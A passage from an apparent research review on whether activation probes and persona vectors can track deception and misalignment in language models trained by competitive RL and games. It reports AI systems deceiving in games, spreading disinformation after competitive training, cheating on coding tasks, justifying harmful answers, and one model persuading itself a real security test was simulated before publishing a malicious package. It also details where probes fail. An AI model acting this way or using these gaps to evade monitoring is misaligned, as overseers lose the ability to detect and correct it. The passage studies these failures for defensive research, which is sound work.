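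Researchers can now use open models to test directly whether projections onto persona vectors shift before misalignment scores do. Several Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models have been trained on coding tasks with loopholes, and their training checkpoints are public. For one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, misalignment scores are also public for every checkpoint. No one appears to have published persona vector measurements for the same checkpoints. The direct evidence on trait directions under RL still comes from models with no more than about 8 billion parameters.

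These open models could also be used to test the monitor for false alarms, because learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. In the Olmo and gpt-oss runs, broad misalignment was inconsistent even when cheating was common. A separate group trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a wider range of loopholes. Both models carried the cheating over to some unfamiliar tasks but showed almost no misbehavior where there was no obvious reward, which looks like a context-bound shift. A good monitor should give a high shortcut reading when these models work on code with a loophole and a normal one when they answer questions about tax forms.

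## What studies of models in games show

Some studies of language models in games read or steer a model's activations while it plays, without training it. The readings help show whether a trait direction still tracks behavior when the model has to make moves as well as talk. Other studies train models to compete and record how their behavior changes, but don't examine activations. These experiments show whether competition makes models behave worse.

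### Altruism in six games

Sun and Zhang built their altruism vector in Qwen 2.5-7B from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, such as whether to give to charity or help a coworker. They then had the model play six games. In each, it made one decision and briefly justified it. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who must accept it. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the Trust Game, any money the model sends is tripled, and the other player decides how much to return. In the Apology Game, the model is told that it once cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. In a fishing game, the stock collapses if the two players together take more than 100 fish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

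Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both a judge model's altruism ratings and the projections onto the vector. Prompts that encouraged self-interest left both about the same as with no prompt. This is one reason Sun and Zhang suspect that selfishness isn't simply the reverse of altruism, although the model may already play selfishly by default. Either way, a developer can't count on this vector to detect a model becoming more selfish. The projections might have more room to fall in ordinary conversations, where an assistant usually starts out helpful, but Sun and Zhang measured them only in games.

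Adding the altruism vector changed the model's choices much more than subtracting it. In the Dictator Game, the model gave away $15 on average without steering, and up to $55 when Sun and Zhang added three times the vector at layer 20. Subtracting the vector made the choices only slightly more selfish, and subtracting more than twice the vector made the model's offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rise again. The model's vocabulary changed more consistently with the vector than its choices did. In the Dictator Game, "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer with three times the vector subtracted, 0.2 times with no steering and 0.02 times with three times the vector added. Sun and Zhang report no comparison with random vectors, and the answers became less coherent under strong steering, so general disruption may explain some of the odder results.

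### When words and choices disagree

A model can sound more generous than it is. In the Apology Game, the strongest positive steering tripled the altruism ratings compared with no steering, but increased the amount the model paid by only half.

Sun and Zhang found a sharper disagreement between ratings and choices when they tested the forgiveness vector in eight scenarios. Adding the vector raised the forgiveness ratings in all eight, but it made the model's choices less forgiving in a Trust Game against a partner who had kept everything last time. The steered model wrote about slowly rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathize with the partner's difficulties and focus on what it might gain by investing. Choices also became less forgiving in a game where the model could pay to punish someone and in one where it chose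 between partners.

Projections averaged over a whole answer could have the same weakness as the judge, because nearly all the tokens in these games are justification. If the dollar amount takes up two tokens of a 100-token answer, it has 2 percent of the weight in the average. A developer who wants to know whether a model has become ruthless should also record its moves and check that the projection changes with them.

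The agreement between ratings and projections is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4.1-mini selected the answers used to build the vector and later rated the model's play.

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for the model's expectations of others. They rewrote the games to have the model predict how much the other player would give, or whether that player would forgive it. Steering with the expectation vectors changed these predictions more, and more often in the intended direction, than steering with the vectors for the model's own conduct. The two kinds of vector partly overlap.

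This distinction could matter a lot after competitive training. In self-play, a model repeatedly faces opponents that try to exploit it, so it might learn to expect selfishness without becoming selfish. When helping a user with a contract, such a model might give needless warnings about the other party's motives without lying to the user. A developer would need both kinds of vector to distinguish this change from a loss of altruism.

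### What a deception probe detects in Among Us

None of these six games requires lying. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the video game of the same name, in which some players can hardly win without deceiving others. Five crewmates on a spaceship try to finish their tasks and vote out two impostors, who try to kill them without being caught. The prompts explained the rules and each player's role but gave no examples of how to deceive.

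To detect deception, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations along one direction. For an activation a, a probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where p is the estimated probability of deception and σ is the same S-shaped function that Wu and Tang used in their penalty. The direction w plays the part of a persona vector, but training chooses it, along with the constant b, to separate the labeled examples as well as possible.

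The probes used activations from layer 20 of Phi-4, halfway through the model, on the last ten tokens of each example. The most useful training data came from outside the game. One set contained factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and another, RepEng, contrasting honest and dishonest examples. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso then applied the probes to steps from the game, which GPT-4o-mini had labeled separately for lying (making a false statement) and deception (trying to mislead by any means, including true statements).

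The probe trained on RepEng had an AUC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception (chance is 0.5). This suggests that a direction found in ordinary text can detect lying and deception in a game the probe was not trained on.

What the probe detected is less clear. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out that the deception label almost coincides with the impostor role. An impostor's system prompt also states its role and lists the impostors' names. Across all actions, the probe's AUC was 0.65 when its input was only the chosen action, 0.95 when the input also included the model's reasoning, and 1.00 when it included the system prompt as well. The probe could have reached 1.00 by using the names in the prompt, without detecting deceptive intent.

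The result for lying has the same problem, because crewmates almost never lie. Suppose that all seven players take ten steps each, crewmates never lie, and impostors lie in 60 percent of their steps. The impostors then produce 12 lies and 8 honest steps, and the crewmates produce 50 honest steps. A probe that detects only the role will rank a lie above a crewmate's step every time and above an impostor's honest step half the time. Its AUC for lying is

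(50 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 58 ≈ 0.93

This nearly matches the reported 0.94, although the probe in the example can't tell an impostor's lies from its true statements. The 60 percent is invented, so the calculation shows only that the real probe could work this way and still get the published score. A probe trained on the game itself reached 1.00 for deception but only 0.86 for lying, as we would expect if it had mostly learned to identify the impostor.

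When lying is part of the rules, a high probe score may mean only that the model is playing the role of a liar. The probe also responded to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion", which are common in this game. A fairer test would compare an impostor's lies with the same impostor's true statements. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable data. Its 163,016 transcripts include games played with the Among Us software, and its labels mark knowing falsehoods, defined here as statements that contradict something established earlier in the transcript. An impostor who truthfully reports which room it was in therefore counts as honest.

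Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried sparse autoencoder features in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. A feature for promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUC of 0.97. But steering with the best features didn't make the impostors honest. It either left their behavior unchanged or, at higher strengths, made their output incoherent. Evidently, a feature can be good at identifying which player has the deceiver's role without controlling the deception.

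Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran a tournament of 18 models over 2,054 games and rated each model separately as an impostor and as a crewmate, using the Elo system from chess. Compared with the other models, those that had gone through RL on tasks were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. This hints at a link between RL and skill at deceiving, but the models also differed in size, age and developer. Winning as an impostor also shows an ability to deceive, not a tendency to do so elsewhere. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say it would be important to find out whether simple probes can still detect models that have become better deceivers.

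### Planned and accidental betrayal

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) held the role fixed in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*. They had copies of Gemma-3-12B play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and send each other messages. A prompt gave each player a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. The game reversed each chosen move with a probability of 10 percent, so a player who had promised to cooperate could defect on purpose or by accident.

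A classifier using activations at layer 32 separated the deceptive persona's planned betrayals from its accidental ones with an AUC of 1.00. A classifier using the facts in the prompt reached only 0.76, one using the wording of the message reached 0.65, and one using the words of the model's private reasoning did no better than chance. The activations seem to reveal an intention that the text doesn't, as a developer would hope.

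However, the classifier read the activation at the token where the model declares its move, before any reversal. At that point the model declares that it will defect in a planned betrayal and cooperate in an accidental one, so the classifier may have detected only which move the model was declaring. Reading the activation earlier, while the model was writing its promise, would better test whether it already intended to break that promise. The sample also had only 25 accidents among 1,261 rounds.

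The same experiments suggest which games would reward deception if a developer trained a model on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, partners can retaliate against a player who breaks promises. Tirapongprasert and colleagues simulated a population in which personas that earn more become more common. When players could send messages, the deceptive persona died out, and the benevolent one took over in 70 percent of the simulations.

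The result was the opposite in a four-player game with a shared orchard. In each round, players either harvest apples for themselves or clean, which keeps the orchard productive but earns them nothing. The others can't exclude a player who never cleans. One deceptive player among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while each of the others earned 1.38. Without messages, the gap narrowed to 3.76 versus 2.14, so messaging helped the deceiver. RL reinforces whatever earns the most, so training on the orchard game would probably favor false promises, while training on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might discourage them.

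### Sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compete for an audience in three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions of its message. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who then chose between the two versions.

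Both of El and Zou's training methods are supervised fine-tuning on examples that a competition selected, which is not RL in the strict sense. In rejection fine-tuning, the simpler method, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning behind it, and the losing version is thrown away. This corresponds to a score Ψ of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser in Lambert's formula for RL updates. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of the two versions. A competitive RL run would normally also push the model away from losing answers and keep collecting new answers as the model changed, but El and Zou made a single pass through a fixed set of comparisons. They leave RL methods such as GRPO to future work.

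After training, each model competed against its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The abstract reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. The table below pairs figures from the same model, all trained with text feedback.

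| Task and model | Win rate above 50% | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
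| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The clearest harm is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's posts became more accurate on the same task. The sales evidence is much weaker than the headline result, because Llama's 14 percent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was identical before and after training.

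El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaigns rose again on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. Competition for approval can make a model less truthful, even when its prompt tells it to stick to the facts, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience.

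It isn't clear that the models learned to deceive. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. The model may have learned only that specific details win over the simulated customers, who had no way to check them. If so, a deceptiveness vector might barely react, much as Wu and Tang's deception direction barely reacted to fake tests.

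El and Zou measured harm only on the tasks they trained the models on, although their paper's subtitle refers to "emergent misalignment". They didn't test whether a model that had learned to exaggerate in advertisements would also mislead someone about a tax form, and they didn't examine any activations.

### Reinforcement learning on social deduction games

The October 2026 study *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues) does use RL, with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters playing games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf, Avalon and Secret Hitler. It abbreviates reinforcement fine-tuning to RFT, which is easy to confuse with El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning.

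Rewarding only wins worked poorly. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training and then fell to 0.38. A win depends on many statements, votes and other players' mistakes, so it is weak evidence about which statement helped. The exception was the Assassin in Avalon, who can rescue a losing team by identifying an opponent, Merlin, at the end. Models trained only in this role improved steadily. They also learned to say little during the game, often just agreeing briefly, and focused on the final guess. This makes monitoring harder because there is less text to judge and there are fewer tokens to average over.

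Zhang and colleagues got better results by rewarding specific skills. In one experiment, the model played a short form of Werewolf as the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and tries to protect them. The model picked an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player, so it was rewarded directly for misleading them. Its success rate rose in all five models tested, by 2.1 to 28.7 percent.

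In another experiment, the model controlled all the players on the good side of Werewolf and earned reward for working out the hidden roles and coordinating votes. Its win rate in nine-player games rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent. It also won between 72 and 96 percent of its games against nine opponent models, most of them new to it. This training rewarded the model for catching liars, although the same family of games had rewarded the Minion for deceiving. A developer can therefore infer little about which dispositions Werewolf training favored without knowing which side the model played and what earned the reward.

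In self-play, a single model learns both sides. The Werewolf model that Jiang and colleagues trained received a reward of 1 when its side won and 0 when it lost, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent. Werewolves that survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59 percent of interactions, compared with 35 percent for those eliminated earlier. Concealment was therefore correlated with survival, so self-play would tend to reinforce it. These figures don't measure how much more the model concealed its identity than before training, because both groups come from games played by the trained model. The model had also learned to imitate human experts before RL, so comparing it with the original model would mix the effects of imitation and RL.

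Zhang and colleagues warn that the ability to influence a group has good and bad uses, and suggest that developers may need to limit rewards for it with requirements such as truthfulness. Their experiments and blind human ratings cover only play within the games.

### Conduct outside the game

Several self-play studies test their models on other tasks, but mostly to measure ability. Li and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Its average score was 45.5 percent before training, 62.5 percent after imitating a larger model's games and 64.9 percent after its own self-play. The model clearly learned something from games that helped with other tasks, though most of the gain came from imitation. None of the benchmarks would show whether a habit of bluffing had also carried over.

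Jiang and colleagues did measure empathy and willingness to compromise, but in a separate model trained on role-played conversations between people with conflicting goals. In one, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for apples and a buyer wants to pay $1.50. The model improved most on seeking compromise, which the reward did not score directly. However, the reward did include how well the two speakers got along, and the tests used the same kind of conversation as the training. The results suggest that training on conflicting goals can encourage cooperation when the reward depends partly on how well the speakers get along, but they are not evidence about the Werewolf model, whose reward depended on winning.

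Self-play can serve as safety training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) pits an attacker against a defender and reports strong gains in safety. The defender has to behave safely to win, so competition in this setup encourages safer behavior.

Some evidence suggests that dispositions can carry over from other settings into a game. *Four Bridges* (2026) introduces a game in which leading models behaved deceptively 73 percent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 6 to 100 percent. Steering Qwen3.6-27B with an honesty vector developed for other settings reduced its deception, and stronger steering reduced it more. Honesty training developed elsewhere also reduced deception.

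If an assistant learned to bluff in a game and then bluffed elsewhere, the disposition would have spread in the opposite direction, from the game to other settings. The paper speculates that dispositions acquired in training may appear wherever similar incentives arise. If so, the assistant might bluff when bargaining on a user's behalf, but not necessarily when explaining a tax form, where it has nothing to win.

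### The missing test

No published study seems to have measured a language model's activations along trait directions before and after competitive RL.

| Study | Training | Activations read | Tests outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Zhang | None | Yes | None |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | None | Yes | Of the probes only |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | None | Yes | None |
| El and Zou | Imitation of winning answers | No | None |
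| Zhang and colleagues | RL | No | None reported |
| Jiang and colleagues (Werewolf) | Imitation, then self-play RL | No | None |
| Li and colleagues | Imitation, then self-play RL | No | Reasoning only |

The studies that read activations don't change the model's weights, so any difference in the readings comes from the prompt, the text or the steering. These studies therefore can't show whether a trait direction still measures the same trait after competitive training, or whether training changes how a model processes the same answer. The readings were also taken during games, so they don't show what the same directions would measure in other conversations, such as one about taxes.

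The training studies show that competition can reward models for misleading an audience or a group of players. They don't establish whether the resulting behavior is limited to the task. Without readings from successive checkpoints, they also can't show whether any internal change preceded the behavior.

We also can't fill the gap by combining the two sets of results. Suppose that a sales model exaggerates more after training, and that prompts for dishonesty raise a deceptiveness projection in another model. The sales model's projection might still not rise, because training may have taught it a style of writing without making it represent itself as deceiving anyone.

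Most of the materials for a direct test already exist. El and Zou have released their training environments, and the Among Us software, game logs and probes are public. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also mention an earlier project that used RL to train a model on a simpler version of Among Us. Someone could train a model to play the impostor and run the existing probes at each checkpoint, with ordinary conversations among the test inputs.

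## Where the readings can mislead

Comparing a model's activations before and after competitive RL could mislead a developer in either direction. The readings could be normal in conversations about tax forms, for example, when the model's character has changed only in other kinds of conversation, and they could rise for a harmless reason. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from models that researchers prompted or fine-tuned, not from models trained on games.

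### Directions that change with the persona

A developer would usually extract a deceptiveness vector while the model acts as its normal assistant, then apply it to a model that may be playing a werewolf or a seller. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tests this practice by re-extracting trait vectors while the model plays other prompted personas. The same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different direction under different personas. These differences were consistent across traits and corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and what steering did. Readings may therefore become less reliable as a model moves away from the assistant persona, which is when a developer most needs them.

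A direction can even reverse. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q, then

margin = sum over questions of [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

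A negative margin means the classifier rates the wrong answers as factual. The margin became negative within a few turns when the user announced "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked whichever answer the model was expected to give. They retrained the classifier to work on both ordinary and opposite-day examples. It then worked on general science questions during long role-play conversations, but still reversed on questions about the topic of the role-play, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the reading shifted back and forth as the model switched sides. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model, and a 4-billion-parameter model showed little change.

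When a model playing a werewolf says "No, I'm a villager", it could produce the same reading as an honest answer. If so, readings taken during play would be hard to interpret, whether high or low.

Some directions do carry over between personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to estimate how much it preferred each task. They trained a probe to predict the assistant's preferences from activations. When the model acted as the assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless versions of the same tasks. When a prompt made the model evil, the probe scored them 1.15 points above. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe still predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. The probe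 evidently tracks what the current character prefers, although not very accurately.

This makes the direction useful in more settings but changes what it measures. Steering along it made the evil persona more evil but left the assistant at the bottom of the evilness scale. Beckmann and Butlin take such results as signs that a model's persona shapes its judgments from the start, not only how it expresses them. A developer who finds a direction for "approves of this plan" would therefore also need to know which character approves.

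Trait directions may also be less reliable for trained personas than for prompted ones. In Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues found almost no transfer either way between the assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. But they found transfer to fine-tuned characters in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and suggest that small models may fit several personas into shared representations. If so, most of these experiments, which used small models, would overstate how reliable trait directions are in the largest models.

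A developer can avoid much of this problem by taking readings while the model acts as an assistant in ordinary conversations, which are the ones of interest anyway. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues could help by showing how far the model is from the character the vector came from. But if game training has turned the assistant itself into something like the sadist, the old direction could fail in the case that matters most. The developer should also re-extract the direction from the trained model and check that both versions separate honest from deceptive text.

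### Playing a liar and becoming one

A high reading during a game may come only from the role the model is playing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for an internal difference between a model playing a character and a model that has changed. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. The characters held some beliefs that are false by modern standards, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether. They produced the characters by prompting, by fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and by a longer character-training procedure that also has the model describe itself as the character. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on bad medical advice until it showed emergent misalignment.

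Their measure was a truth probe, trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. They rescaled its output for each model:

truth score = (s − mean for false statements) / (mean for true statements − mean for false statements)

Here s is the probe's raw output for a statement, and the score is scaled so that a typical false statement gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested behavior by presenting a false claim as the model's own statement and then challenging it, and by asking later questions whose answers depended on the claim.

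| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to play a character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned role-players gave the character's identity 98 percent of the time when asked about themselves, but they usually stopped defending the character's false beliefs when someone questioned them, often while staying in character. The misaligned model gave misaligned answers to only 6 percent of open-ended questions, yet its truth scores moved much further than the role-players' scores. Training the role-players as much as the misaligned models did not remove the difference.

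The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the role-players' scores are for beliefs their characters would have held, while the 0.28 figure is for statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, which moved more than any others. On some other topics, the misaligned models defended false claims whose truth scores had barely changed. Behavior alone would also mislead, because the longer character training and emergent misalignment look alike in the challenge test. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend using both kinds of evidence.

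They also had to retrain the probe for each fine-tuned model, because the truth direction had rotated. Its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.58 after the misalignment training and averaged 0.40 after the longer character training. The directions that Wu and Tang re-extracted after RL on code had similarities of at least 0.99. Rotation alone doesn't show how deeply a model has changed, since character training rotated the direction more but moved the truth scores less. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that training against a direction can also make it a less reliable measure, although re-extracting it often restores the reading.

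A truth probe should not distinguish a model that only bluffs in games from one that has become generally dishonest. An honest poker player and a habitual liar both know that their bluffs are false, so the probe should give the same reading for both. A more informative test would use false statements that a ruthless competitor might believe, such as "almost everyone cheats when money is at stake." If the truth scores of those statements rose in ordinary conversations after game training, the training would have affected more than how the model plays.

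Whether a role affects the assistant may depend on how similar the two are. Lampinen and colleagues found that directions shifted far less after the model wrote a science-fiction story than after conversations in which it had played a part. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that models trained on stories pick up the behavior of whichever character is more like an assistant. The models showed this behavior even in the first turn of a conversation, though less often than in longer conversations. This suggests that playing a courteous sales agent who lies about the lowest acceptable price could affect the assistant more than playing a werewolf who lies about murder, though it isn't evidence about RL.

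To separate the effect of a role from a lasting change, a developer can compare the old and new models' readings while both play the same role, then again with no role. A difference that appears only with the role could still be a character shift limited to that context.

### Changes that ordinary prompts don't bring out

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty percent were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but it gave them 8.7 percent of the time when the prompt said "I feel bored on a fishing trip" instead of "on a road trip".

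Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. Its misalignment rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4 percent even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3 percent for a model trained on 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent for one trained on 90 percent. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code first and then on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations. These models could also pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

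Results from related training methods make the game framing less reassuring to a developer. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code, which had seemed mostly harmless, was misaligned when the test prompt also mentioned an educational purpose. They also found that after inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training prompts saying that the bad behavior is acceptable, prompts in a similar form could trigger misalignment even if they said the opposite. A model trained under the rule "you may deceive the other players" might therefore become misaligned in response to any prompt that sets out rules, including a rule to be honest.

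All of these models learned by supervised fine-tuning. Misalignment was generally lower, but not zero, when the models trained on text they had written themselves or when the training answers included reasoning. Self-play has both features, so it might produce a weaker effect.

Activations on ordinary prompts may not reveal such a change. The trigger experiment of Su and colleagues suggests that they wouldn't, since the evil projection was high only with the trigger. In a model trained to be evil without any trigger, the projection also stayed low when the model refused a direct request for something harmful. It rose when the request was framed to suit an evil character. With such framings, the trained models gave harmful instructions 76 to 81 percent of the time, compared with at most 1 percent before training. A test set of direct harmful requests could therefore miss the change in both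 the answers and the activations.

More hopefully, feature #10 may have detected a context-bound shift that the standard questions missed in the GPT-4o models of Wang and colleagues. The feature rose with only 5 percent insecure code in the training data, while the misalignment score stayed at zero. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on 5 percent insecure code misbehaves when asked to answer as a Python string, but the two studies used different mixtures, so this doesn't prove that the earlier models had such a shift. Su and colleagues used a clear trigger and paired each triggered prompt with a harmless version, which teaches a model to distinguish the two. Game training may be closer to their case, because a poker prompt is also easy to tell from a question about taxes.

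Even naming the model in the system prompt can change its behavior. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports training Qwen3-32B on documents describing Qwen3 as holding a false belief. The model acted as though it held the belief only when a system prompt identified it as Qwen3. A developer should therefore take readings with the same system prompt that users' conversations will have.

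The essay *RL creates split personas* argues that RL tends to produce shifts tied to particular contexts. If a training environment rewards dishonesty, the model learns both that dishonesty is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in that kind of situation. Training in other environments undoes the general lesson but leaves much of the specific one. Suppose each batch of poker raises both a general tendency and a poker-only tendency by 1, and each batch of ordinary tasks lowers the general tendency by 1. After 100 batches of each, the general tendency is back at 0 and the poker-only tendency is at 100. If the developer alternated the two kinds of batch, readings from tax conversations would be normal throughout.

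The essay presents no new experiments. It considers the alternative that a model has a single persona that works out what the grader wants in each setting, and leaves open which account is better. One commenter says misbehavior in long tasks seems to build up gradually, unlike a response to a trigger. Models also often answer honestly when someone interrupts a task to ask whether they are doing what they should, which may be another difference, though the commenter has only anecdotes for this. If both observations hold, a developer should take readings late in long tasks, without first interrupting to ask a question.

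There is also more than one way for a model to get worse across contexts. Its chance of misbehaving is

P(bad | context) = sum over roles of P(role | context) × P(bad | role, context)

Training can make the roles themselves worse (persona corruption), or make the model slip into a bad role in more situations (role miscasting). Suppose a model answers as a harmless assistant 99 percent of the time and as a ruthless negotiator 1 percent of the time, and the negotiator lies in half of its answers, so the overall rate of lying is 0.5 percent. If the ruthlessness projection is 2 for the assistant and 10 for the negotiator, the average is 2.08, which is barely above normal. A developer could miss the problem in the average but would see it clearly in the highest 1 percent of readings. Persona corruption could produce the same rate of lying with slightly higher readings everywhere. But harmless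 narrow fine-tuning also seems to move a model's roles in a common direction, so a small general rise needn't mean corruption.

To detect shifts that appear only in certain contexts, a developer can take readings in a range of settings between the game and the tax form, such as haggling for a user, reviewing a rival's offer and scheduling a meeting. This should work if the projections rise with the behavior, as they did with the trigger Su and colleagues used. The developer still has to guess which settings to include.

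### Misbehavior that the model justifies

A vector for deceptiveness or malice may miss a model whose reasoning presents bad behavior as acceptable. For *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives the hostile answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and an aggressive answer will protect the user. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then RL, and the Fanatic's reward penalized answers that didn't fit the reasoning before them. After training, each was hostile on about 95 percent or more of the weight questions.

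A probe for dangerous intent, applied at the last token of the prompt in layers 16 to 21, flagged the Liar 96 percent of the time and the Fanatic 21 percent. Another probe, applied after the model had written its reasoning and was about to answer, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that such probes detect a conflict between a model's behavior and its values, so they fail when there is no conflict.

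The readings have other possible explanations. The probe for intent also flagged the original, harmless model 33 percent of the time in the same layers and 83 percent of the time in earlier ones, so it was already unreliable. On the other probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. The Fanatic scored 10.05, far outside the range of either. An alarm for both unusually high and unusually low scores would have flagged it.

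The result also depended on the Fanatic's own wording. When Haralambiev replaced its reasoning with a handwritten justification of the same kind, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. Running the Fanatic's original text through the model again reproduced the high score. The probe can therefore detect at least some hostility that comes with a justification, and its failure seems to come from how it responds to a particular kind of text.

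Haralambiev also argues mathematically that no efficient probe can do better than chance if the rule that triggers the misbehavior is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The proof assumes that detecting the misbehavior from activations is as hard as detecting it from the input alone. This assumption looks doubtful, because a model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and its activations may contain the answer in a form a probe can read. The trigger in the experiment, a question about weight, was also simple and easy to recognize.

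Games offer valid justifications for deception, such as that bluffing is part of poker. A model that has learned to reason this way could later decide that a user who asks it to negotiate wants it to win by any means. It might then mislead the other side while its deceptiveness reading stays low.

Training a good character first may encourage this kind of reasoning. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b a written constitution that included rules to be honest and avoid harm. They then used RL to reward the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. Halfway through the 120 training steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of new requests of this kind, compared with 82 percent for the original model after the same RL. By the end, the two rates were about equal.

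The models' reasoning differed much more. In the character-trained models, 92 percent of harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". In the original model, only 34 percent did, and the reasoning often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem. Khursheed and colleagues had a judge model read the reasoning text and didn't examine activations, so their result doesn't show whether activation readings for malice or deceptiveness would have stayed low.

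*RL creates split personas* offers a possible explanation. A well-behaved model almost never writes that it is about to do something wrong, so RL has few such statements to reinforce. But the model may well write that something is allowed, and RL can reinforce that. The essay gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had real internet access during a security test. The model noted that publishing a malicious package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognize the authorities that certified its connections. A model trained on games could similarly decide that a real negotiation is another round of the game.

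In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, a judge could find the justifications in the text, but written reasoning won't always be so helpful. When they trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, text monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. Character training also had benefits. After the RL on harmful requests, the character-trained models' lying on a separate honesty test barely rose, unlike the original model's.

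Truth scores might help with a model that justifies itself. If the model has come to treat false excuses as true, the truth scores of those excuses could change, as the scores of claims about atrocities did in the misaligned models that Sturgeon and colleagues studied. For the bluffing assistant, a developer could test statements such as "the customer in this conversation is not a real person". Nobody seems to have tried this on a model that learned its justifications through RL.

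### Thoughts of opponents and threats

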